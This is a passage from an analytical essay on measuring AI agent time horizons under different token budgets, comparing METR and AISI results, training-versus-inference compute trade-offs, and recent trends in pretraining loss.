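For 80 percent, the expression in brackets is 1/4. If *β* = 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, which is about what METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If *β* = 0.6, it is a tenth. An 80 percent horizon therefore depends on the steepness of the whole curve, so evaluators need good data on both short and long tasks to estimate it.

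The curve also averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 has a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

### Why a cap removes the longest tasks first

Suppose an agent with unlimited tokens would solve 90 percent of tasks of every length. A typical solution takes 1 million tokens for each hour the task would take a human, and about two thirds of solutions take between half and twice that. The table gives the agent's success rate under two token caps.

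| Human time for the task | Cap of 2.5 million tokens | Cap of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 22% | 90% |
| 16 hours | under 1% | 85% |

The agent's 80 percent horizon is about 64 minutes under the smaller cap and 21 hours under the larger one. An evaluator who saw only the result under the smaller cap would conclude that the agent can't handle long tasks, because a run cut off just before it succeeded is scored the same as one that had no chance of succeeding.

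In this example, the horizon grows 20-fold, the same as the budget, because the cap is the only thing that makes long tasks harder. Real agents also fail on long tasks for other reasons.

### AISI's horizons at two budgets

In July 2026, AISI published a comparison of 80 percent time horizons on its private security tasks at different token budgets. When the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the frontier, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

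With 20 times the tokens, the horizon was six to seven times as long. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, so the horizon grew by a factor of about 1.5 with each doubling of the budget. As a power law, the horizon grew roughly as the budget to the power 0.6 to 0.65.

The estimates of 40 minutes and 4 hours lie well within the range of AISI's tasks, but the 14-hour estimate exceeds the longest, which takes an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, AISI said in May, and few of those have measured human times. AISI also said then that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons. The July estimates come from a penalised fit, which adds a term that discourages extreme parameter values. This method can produce an estimate even when an agent solves nearly every task, but the estimate then depends partly on the penalty.

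The 2-hour horizon is also odd because, under the same cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. The horizon would have to reflect failures on shorter tasks, unless AISI read it off the trend line instead of taking it from one model. If the best models fail more on some medium-length tasks than on the longest ones, a curve in which success always falls with task length describes them poorly.

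### Why 4.7 months can't simply be divided by 1.6

For models released over the past year, AISI found that the frontier trend was about 60 percent steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. It had earlier estimated that horizons at the smaller budget were doubling every 4.7 months. Dividing 4.7 by 1.6 gives 2.9 months, but this may not be a reliable estimate of the doubling time at the larger budget.

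Combining the 4.7-month estimate with the 60 percent figure would mix two periods. AISI made the estimate in February 2026 from models released since late 2024. It did not include Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which both scored well above the trend. The 60 percent figure compares two trend lines through the models of the past year, and AISI does not give a doubling time for the lower line. If that doubling time were 4 months, the upper line's would be 2.5 months; if it were 3 months, the upper line's would be 1.9 months.

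Such estimates depend considerably on the period chosen. METR (2026) found that the 50 percent horizon on its original task suite doubled every 196 days over the whole record, but every 165 days among models from 2023 onwards. AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months for security tasks in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

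The 60 percent figure does imply that extra tokens have become more valuable. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the small budget, a number chosen only for illustration, it grows about 6-fold in a year at that budget and 17-fold at the large one. If using 20 times the tokens multiplies the horizon by seven at the end of that year, it multiplied the horizon by only about 2.4 at the start. This agrees with the steeper budget curves that McFadyen and colleagues found for newer models, and with *EdgeBench*, where the gain from two hours of work doubled about every three months.

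The exact figure could easily change, because the newest models affect the slope most and have the least certain horizons. On the same illustrative numbers, if the frontier's horizon at the large budget were 7 hours instead of 14, a line joining the first and last points would make the upper trend only about 20 percent steeper than the lower one.

### What a fixed cap holds constant

AISI kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens to compare new models with old ones and to keep the horizons measurable. It says this understates what current models can do. METR instead checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens, though it doesn't give the limit on its page. AISI calculates that METR's 80 percent horizons for software have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

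Both ways of setting the token budget affect the measured trend. If evaluators raise the budget until more tokens no longer improve results, part of the trend comes from newer models using more tokens. A fixed cap avoids that, but it allows fewer tokens per hour of human work as horizons lengthen. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes, so the cap allowed about 9 million tokens per hour of human work at that length. For a 2-hour task, the same cap allows 1.25 million tokens per hour.

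Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that spending more tokens on a bigger task shouldn't count as inference scaling if the agent's cost stays at the same fraction of the human cost, since people also spend more time on bigger tasks. Inference scaling in the sense that matters begins when returns level off and each further gain in horizon takes a growing fraction of the human cost.

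A budget of 50 million tokens is modest compared with the cost of expert labor. In AISI's March study, no run under that cap cost more than $60. At an assumed $100 an hour, 14 hours of an expert's work costs $1,400, so a $60 run costs about 4 percent as much. This supports treating the larger budget as more realistic, at least for a user who can tell when a run has succeeded.

### How many tokens an hour of human work takes

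Redwood Research's argument requires token use to rise roughly in proportion to human time. AISI tested this on 78 of its security tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. For each task, it took the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a success and compared them with the time a skilled person needs. The relation was a power law:

*tokens needed ∝ (human time)^γ*

with an exponent *γ* of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task ten times as long needs ten times the tokens. With 0.7, it needs five times as many.

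In the same footnote, AISI gives a rule of thumb that doesn't fit these exponents. It says that a one-minute task costs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies the time by 60 and the tokens by about 1,000, which requires an exponent of

*ln 1,000 / ln 60 ≈ 1.7*

Going from an hour-long task to one that takes a 40-hour week requires an exponent of about 1.9. Generous rounding doesn't remove the difference from AISI's fitted exponents. Even if a one-minute task takes as many as 10,000 tokens and a week-long task only 1 billion, the exponent over the whole range is about 1.5. With AISI's exponents and 5,000 tokens for a one-minute task, an hour-long task would need between 90,000 and 300,000 tokens, well short of millions.

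AISI says a fuller account is forthcoming. This is probably *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, but its abstract gives no exponent, so the discrepancy remains.

The rule of thumb may describe typical runs, while the fit uses the successful runs that used the fewest tokens. Without compaction, rereading makes a typical run's token use grow faster than its length. The agent in the sixty-step run from the first section read 4.14 million tokens, and it would have read 190,000 in ten steps. Six times as many steps therefore take 22 times as many tokens, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.7.

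The fitted exponent may also be too low. Errors in the human times flatten the fitted line, since some tasks that look long are actually short and need few tokens. The data also omit long tasks that no agent solved within its budget, and these are likely to need the most tokens.

AISI's other results are mixed. The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated attack, took every model at least 30 million tokens. If an hour-long task takes 2 million tokens, 30 million implies an exponent of 0.9, in line with the fit. The horizons AISI measured at two budgets are closer to the rule of thumb. If the budget alone limited an agent, 20 times the tokens would extend its horizon by a factor of 20^(1/*γ*), which is between 20 and 72 for the fitted exponents and about 6 for an exponent of 1.7. AISI measured a factor of 6 to 7. But this match is weak evidence, because agents that fail on long tasks for reasons other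 than the cap would also gain less than 20-fold.

### Difficulty ratings predict token use weakly

A power law fitted across many tasks can still be a poor guide to how many tokens a single task needs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests. Experts had estimated how long each problem would take a developer. The rank correlation between these estimates and the tokens used was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Of the problems rated under 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour, and 11.1 percent of those rated over an hour used fewer than the average problem rated under 15 minutes.

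The two studies cover very different ranges of task length, which may partly explain why this result seems to contradict AISI's. Only three of the 500 problems were rated above four hours, and the ratings fall into a few broad groups. With an exponent of 0.85, a 2-hour task needs about eight times as many tokens as a 10-minute task, and ordinary differences between problems can hide much of that gap. A 20-hour task needs about 400 times as many tokens as a 1-minute task. Bai and colleagues also averaged over whole runs, including failures, whereas AISI took the success that used the fewest tokens across many models, which removed most of the wasted tokens.

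Agents waste many tokens. On the same problem, an agent's highest-token run typically used twice as many tokens as its lowest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. Accuracy rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the next of the four, then levelled off. In the high-token runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. This doesn't show that a higher cap does harm, because going badly tends to make a run longer.

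Token use also differs between models. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the models ranked the same by token use on the problems that all of them solved. A cap of 2.5 million tokens is therefore much tighter for some models than for others, and can change which one looks better. Evaluators can't fix this by asking the agents to estimate their token use, because the estimates were too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use.

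### METR's latest horizons

METR's figures have quickly reached the top of its task suite, as Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the 50 percent horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

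The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Compared with a horizon of 5 hours, that could mean anything from almost no progress to a thirteenfold gain. In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, it could give no robust horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

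A shortage of long tasks makes it hard to estimate the task length at which a very capable model succeeds half the time. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take at least eight hours, and only five of those 31 have measured human times. Metavert counts just five tasks that take 16 hours or more. When a model solves nearly every task, there are almost no failures to use in fitting the curve.

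METR's newest update, from November 20, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that are becoming harder to measure as they grow. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that call for judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A horizon measured on automatically scored software tasks doesn't apply to work that calls for judgment, whatever the budget.

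### How solid the levels and the slopes are

Several reanalyses of METR's data find that the trend is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

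A shift that affects all tasks equally raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. But an error could change the slope if, for example, METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, whose faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data.

None of these variations changed the token budget. AISI's 60 percent difference was measured on other tasks and depends on an uncertain fit, but it is far larger than 10 percent. The budget may therefore affect the measured pace of progress more than all the uncertainty about human times does.

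Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether equal steps on the chart mean equal progress. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. When Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's method. They don't dispute that growth has been exponential, but they note that 29 percent of the human times are values supplied by experts rather than valid measurements.

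Time horizons at high reliability are even harder to estimate. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss in which the 80 percent horizon changed by about a factor of ten when Moss allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. AISI's comparison uses 80 percent horizons, so its estimates in hours may be sensitive to the same choice. The ratio between two budgets should be less affected if AISI fits both in the same way. In another analysis Zhao cites, requiring four successes in four runs made the 50 percent horizon about 2.3 times shorter. The shorter figure is more useful for a company that needs an agent to work every time.

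### Curves and minimum budgets

AISI now wants evaluators to publish how a model's score changes with its budget, as do McFadyen and colleagues. AISI already tests frontier models at several budgets and reports reliability and reach at each, so readers can see whether a model has stopped improving or has run out of tokens.

In a July note, METR (2026) derives measures of ability from similar curves, which plot score against the tokens, time or money used. To compare agents with people, an evaluator has to convert what each uses into one unit, such as dollars. METR draws the agents' curves as flattening sooner than people's, which it considers accurate for most tasks today. Two agents with the same horizon can have very different prospects if one's curve is still climbing and the other's is flat.

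Measuring full curves takes a lot of compute, so AISI is also trying to define a minimum informative budget, the smallest at which a result reflects the model and not just the cap. It proposes checking whether the model's reach has stopped rising with more compute.

Counting how often runs hit the token limit is not enough to tell whether a higher limit would improve results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a joint testing exercise in which one model reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81 percent of the Cybench tasks it failed, and another did so on 19 percent. Doubling the first model's limit to 5 million tokens changed little. But a single doubling is weak evidence of a plateau, since about 8 percent of AISI's own security tasks needed more than 10 million tokens.

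Jorgensen and colleagues offer a way to learn more from runs with small token budgets. They find that the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed at a given task varies little from run to run on a logarithmic scale. Success at each task therefore goes from unlikely to likely over a fairly narrow range of budgets. If a task usually takes 10 million tokens, ten runs of 1 million tokens each would mostly fail, and an evaluator would learn little about how the agent performs with a full budget.

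Twenty runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation takes five runs on each of 107 tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.75 billion tokens in total. The shorter version uses at most 2.1 billion tokens if the 20 runs are per task, or 20 million if they are the total. It can show which model is stronger, but Jorgensen and colleagues found that it is hard to predict which additional tasks a new model will complete, so evaluators will still need long runs to find out what it can do.

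## Statistical comparisons of training compute and inference compute

Newer models differ from older ones in both their training and how well they use a large token budget, so a trend line through many models mixes the two effects. To separate them, researchers have estimated how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute, and how much recent progress came from each.

### Scaling laws for training

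Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Researchers call its average error the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to each correct token, averaged over the text, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as developers enlarge the model and its training data. In a well-known law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, a model with *N* weights trained on *D* tokens has a loss of

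*L = E + A·N^−a + B·D^−b*

Here *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to trained models. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations. If *a* is 0.3, a tenfold increase in weights halves the term *A·N^−a*, and the next tenfold increase halves it again. Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore lowers the loss by less than the one before.

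Running a model with *N* parameters takes about 2*N* operations per token, so smaller models need less compute to run, and a developer can make up for a smaller size with more training data. Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI calculated in 2023 that using about 16 times as much training compute can cut inference compute per token to a fifth without raising the loss.

### An exchange rate from 2023

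Villalobos and Atkinson also studied the opposite trade, in which extra inference compute makes up for less training. They looked at techniques such as sampling many answers, searching through possible moves in a game and reasoning step by step. As a rule of thumb, each technique can replace about one order of magnitude of training compute with somewhat more than one order of magnitude of inference compute. How far the trade can go depends on the task:

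| Kind of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Tasks that need sequential reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and cheap parallel attempts | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1 million times |

The rule for most language tasks excludes those that need specific facts, since a model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. Making answers easy to check mainly increases how much training compute repeated sampling can replace. When answers are hard to check, sampling can replace at most about a tenfold increase in training compute, which takes about 28 times the inference compute. The researchers had seen sampling replace much more than that only in coding problems and formal proofs, where a verifier can pick out one correct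 answer among a million.

A developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model, so cutting training costs by a factor of ten can save money even if each answer costs 30 times as much. Suppose a developer can spend $100 million training a model that answers a question for 1 cent, or $10 million training a weaker model that needs 30 cents' worth of compute to answer equally well. The weaker model is cheaper overall for up to about 310 million answers. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to keep inference cheap in models they sell widely, while developers and a few customers could get much better results from the same models by spending more per answer.

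Their rule describes models of the GPT-4 generation, which produced little text before answering. Current models often reason at length, so their users are already using some of the extra inference compute that the rule trades against training compute.

### A newer estimate from released models

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for a similar exchange rate in published benchmark scores. The analysis responds to a proposal by MIRI, a research institute, for an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Such a ban would achieve less if developers could get the same results by running smaller models for longer.

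Ruiloba Portilla grouped the scores by training compute and by tokens used, and averaged the scores of the best models in each group. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. Ruiloba Portilla then grouped the models by release date instead. Extra tokens had diminishing returns in every half-year period, but on most of the benchmarks the number of tokens at which scores peaked grew over time.

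The exchange rate between training and inference compute comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70 percent, one group of models needed 111,300 tokens, while a group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, in line with Villalobos and Atkinson's rule. But 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The corrected figure still fits the rule for most language tasks.

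A more important problem is that these figures are in tokens, while the 2023 rule is in compute. Each token takes more compute on a larger model. If developers use extra training compute to increase weights and data by the same factor, ten times the training compute gives a model about 3.2 times as many weights. The smaller model, using 14.4 times as many tokens, would then need about 4.6 times the larger model's inference compute. Substituting inference for training would therefore take less extra inference compute than the token count suggests.

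The correction is smaller for models that use only some of their weights for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many weights per token. At that ratio, 14.4 times the tokens would mean about ten times the compute. Text length also matters. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the delay before the first token grows with the square of the prompt length for two GPT-5.6 models, but almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

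The two gpt-oss models also allow a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI released them on the same day and each has three reasoning settings. The larger model scored higher at every budget. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks, but this comparison suggests the opposite. If the better-trained model gains more from each token on hard tasks, it is harder for a less well-trained model to catch up by using more tokens.

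Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent change over time in how much models gain per token, whereas McFadyen and colleagues found steeper curves for newer models on security tasks. McFadyen and colleagues measured steepness against the logarithm of the budget, and Ruiloba Portilla measured it against the number of tokens itself. If a model gains 10 points each time its tokens increase tenfold, the gain per token is ten times smaller between 100,000 and 1 million tokens than between 10,000 and 100,000. As newer models use more tokens, their gain per token can fall even if they gain as much from each tenfold increase as older models did.

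### Why pooled data can't isolate the cause

Along a curve drawn through many models, both the model and the token budget vary. In this invented example, both models gain 10 points from ten times as many tokens, but the newer model is better and usually writes more.

| Tokens used | Older model's score | Newer model's score | Average of the available scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | none | 40 |
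| 100,000 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 million | none | 80 | 80 |

The average rises by 20 points with each tenfold increase, twice the true effect. The average can also fall when the true effect is positive. If the newer model scores 70 with 10,000 tokens and 80 with 100,000, while the older one scores 50 with 100,000 and 60 with 1 million, the average falls from 70 to 60 as token use rises. Extra tokens then seem to lower scores, although each model gains 10 points from a tenfold increase.

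Averaging only the best models in each group removes some weak ones, but it doesn't solve this problem. The estimate for training has the same weakness, because models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in their data and design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the data and published methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a 2025 model could match a 2019 model with about a forty-fourth of the compute. Their models were far smaller than frontier models, so the gains may differ in size at the frontier.

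Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that developers began using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and written reasoning within the same few months. Reinforcement learning is a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts problems and training makes the behaviour that succeeds more likely. The overlap makes the causes even harder to separate, because the date of a rise in scores can't show which of these changes produced it.

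### Dividing up the gains from reasoning models

In the October 2025 essay *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of longer reasoning. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, which reasons before it answers, with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which did not have this reinforcement learning. Ord assumed that Anthropic had built the newer model from the older one.

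On a set of hard mathematics problems called MATH level 5, Sonnet 3.7's score rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the tokens it used. Ord extended this line back to the number of tokens that Sonnet 3.5 used. At that point the line was 6 points above Sonnet 3.5's actual score, so Ord credited those 6 points to reinforcement learning. Sonnet 3.7 could also reason for up to 30 times as long, which added another 28 points. The share of the gain from longer reasoning is therefore

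*28 / (6 + 28) = 0.82*

Ord repeated the calculation on GPQA Diamond and on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

A 30-fold increase in tokens is nearly five doublings, so each doubling added about 5.7 points on MATH level 5. At the same reasoning length, the training raised the score by about as much as one doubling of tokens.

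These percentages depend on measuring the benefit of training at the shorter length. Ord says that Sonnet 3.7 could use 30 times as many tokens productively because of its training. Suppose Sonnet 3.5 would have gained only 5 points from the same number of tokens. Training would then account for the other 29 of the 34 points, or 85 percent, when measured at the longer length. Both calculations would be correct, because most of the gain requires both training and longer reasoning.

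Ord's percentages are therefore best read as the share of the gain that users must pay for each time they run the model, not the share that would have occurred without better training. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited about half the gain to training and half to inference compute, by comparing Sonnet 3.5 with Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched off. But even in that mode, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much reasoning as Sonnet 3.5, so some of the gain they credited to training came from extra tokens.

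The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one pair of models from one company. The straight line can't continue indefinitely because scores must stay between 0 and 100 percent, and this matters most on OTIS Mock AIME. Ord reports that an S-shaped curve still gives training the smaller share. Comparing successive reasoning models would be more useful, but outsiders can't tell how much of the difference between them comes from reinforcement learning.

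### How long the extra cost lasts

Ord is concerned that an answer that uses 30 times as many tokens costs 30 times as much every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that a given level of performance soon gets cheaper, as models need fewer tokens and developers find cheaper ways to produce each one. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, while in December GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold per year.

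Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. At that rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

Other estimates are higher. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a collection of benchmarks fell about 73-fold per year, or 27-fold with a different way of averaging. Epoch AI's summary of key findings gives a range of 9 to 900 times per year, depending on the level of performance. In its February reply, Epoch AI considers those earlier price estimates weak evidence for this question because they leave out reasoning models and tasks where long outputs are useful. Models that do better on benchmarks than in real use can also distort the estimates. Still, Epoch AI reported in October that AI prices at a given level of performance were falling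 faster than those of any earlier transformative technology.

Developers can also use inference compute to produce training data. A strong model can reason at length about many problems, and a smaller model can then learn from the written reasoning. The developer pays for the long reasoning once, and later users get some of its benefit at a lower price. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have shrunk by about half every 15 months relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, a sign that developers design for cheap inference.

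Falling prices resolve Ord's worry about lasting costs, but they don't change how much of the original gain came from longer reasoning. They also help less at the frontier, where users want the newest capability before its price has fallen. Epoch AI expects the price decline to slow at some point, because very small models may be unable to do general agentic work, and models trained to imitate larger ones can be brittle.

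Epoch AI also disputes Ord's estimate that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Ord took this from OpenAI's charts for o1, on which 100 times the inference compute raised scores from about 20 to 80 percent, and 100 times the training compute raised them from about 33 to 66. A gain of 60 points would then take

*100^(60/33) ≈ 4,300*

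times the training compute, and rounding the difference in slopes to a factor of two gives 10,000. The result is very sensitive to the slope. A training method with twice the slope would need only about 66 times as much compute, and Epoch AI cites a study at smaller scale in which one method had more than twice the slope of another. The o1 charts also have few points and no numbers on their compute axes.

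### Larger tasks or higher spending on the same task

Redwood Research counts growing token use as inference scaling only when an agent's cost rises as a share of the cost of a human doing the same task. Suppose a skilled person costs $100 an hour and an agent completes a one-hour task for $5. The table shows two ways the agent's cost could grow with task length. In one, cost rises in proportion to length. In the other, doubling the length takes eight times the compute, a rate Redwood Research suggests for easily checked tasks once returns have started to level off.

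| Task length | Human cost | Agent cost, proportional | Share of human cost | Agent cost, eightfold per doubling | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $5 | 5% | $5 | 5% |
| 2 hours | $200 | $10 | 5% | $40 | 20% |
| 4 hours | $400 | $20 | 5% | $320 | 80% |
| 8 hours | $800 | $40 | 5% | $2,560 | 320% |

The total cost rises in both cases. If it rises in proportion to task length, an eight-hour task is as good value as a one-hour task, and the growth can continue. With the steeper increase, the agent costs more than the person before it reaches eight hours, so the extra length came from increases in spending that can't be repeated many times.

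Redwood Research suspects that progress in 2025 mostly came from models that could do larger tasks at a similar share of human cost. The charts that illustrate this judgement use invented data. One test would be whether the cost of the longest tasks that agents complete is doubling faster than the length of those tasks.

AISI compared two token budgets while holding the model fixed. With 20 times the tokens, time horizons grew six- to sevenfold, so the token budget per hour of human work roughly tripled. That increase per hour is inference scaling in Redwood Research's sense, although AISI compared token caps, not the tokens the agents used.

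In Ord's benchmarks, the model uses up to 30 times as many tokens on the same questions, so spending per task clearly rises. But the cost may still be small compared with a person's. If a problem takes a person six minutes, worth $10 at the same hourly rate, and the agent's cost rises from 1 cent to 30 cents, the agent's cost rises from 0.1 to only 3 percent of the person's. A developer can afford a large increase in inference compute when the initial cost is tiny, but can't repeat it many times before the agent costs as much as the person.

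### Had pretraining really stalled?

Ord's essay assumes that the growth of pretraining compute had stalled, which would leave reinforcement learning and inference as the main ways to use more compute. OpenAI's figures from November 2026 can be used to check whether pretraining was still producing gains. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of internal code excluded from training.

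Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Because the loss is an average of logarithms, a fall of 0.156 raises the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens by 17 percent. If this mean starts at 50 percent, it reaches 58.4 percent after a year at the new rate, compared with 51.1 percent at the old rate.

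On these lines, the loss fell by about 0.12 in nine months of 2026, after falling by about 0.07 in the previous three years. The ratio between the two rates of decline depends on how the lines are drawn. METR gives a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Ord's premise therefore fits OpenAI's models fairly well up to the end of 2025, but not afterwards. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell a lot by GPT-6.2. The exception in the flat period was GPT-4.5, a larger model that did about as well as the much later GPT-5.5, so larger models could evidently still achieve a lower loss.

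Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* similarly argues that the scaling of pretraining had only paused, because companies ran short of chips and found cheaper ways to improve their models. It quotes an estimate that a training run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 chips, eight times the number that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4.

The premise fits Anthropic less well, even though Ord's calculation used Anthropic's models. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR's reading of the curve is that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. METR also thinks Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies measured loss on different data, so the levels can't be compared.

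### What the acceleration could mean

The scaling law alone doesn't predict a change like this. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. If compute grows steadily, the scaling law predicts that loss will fall slightly less each year. A sudden acceleration requires better data, better training methods or an unusually large increase in compute. OpenAI's chart can't show which of these was responsible, because it plots loss against release date. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

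The steep fall may also be a temporary catch-up. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the company's president described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. On this reading, the steep line reflects delayed progress and is weak evidence about the next few years. Averaged over the whole period from GPT-3.5 to late 2026, the fall is about 0.047 per year, roughly twice the earlier rate instead of seven times.

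Ord suspects the sudden change may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. The test data are a small set of OpenAI's own code, and newer models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss could fall faster on code than on other text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested 19 open-weight models on web text, code and mixed data, and the choice of data made little difference to its main result. This makes Ord's objection less likely to be decisive, but the test included none of OpenAI's closed models.

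### Progress that pretraining loss misses

A lower loss doesn't translate directly into better results on tasks. METR found no change of pace in either Epoch AI's index of model capabilities or its own when OpenAI's loss began falling faster. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers suggest in a note from December 5 that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Better use of tokens could have raised benchmark scores while the loss hardly changed, and a lower loss could have become the main source of gains later. METR has not shown that this explanation is right.

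Reasoning models show that capability can rise without a lower pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. This loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect gains from that stage. The 22-point difference doesn't show how much of the gain came from training and how much from inference, because o3 had more reinforcement learning and also reasoned for longer.

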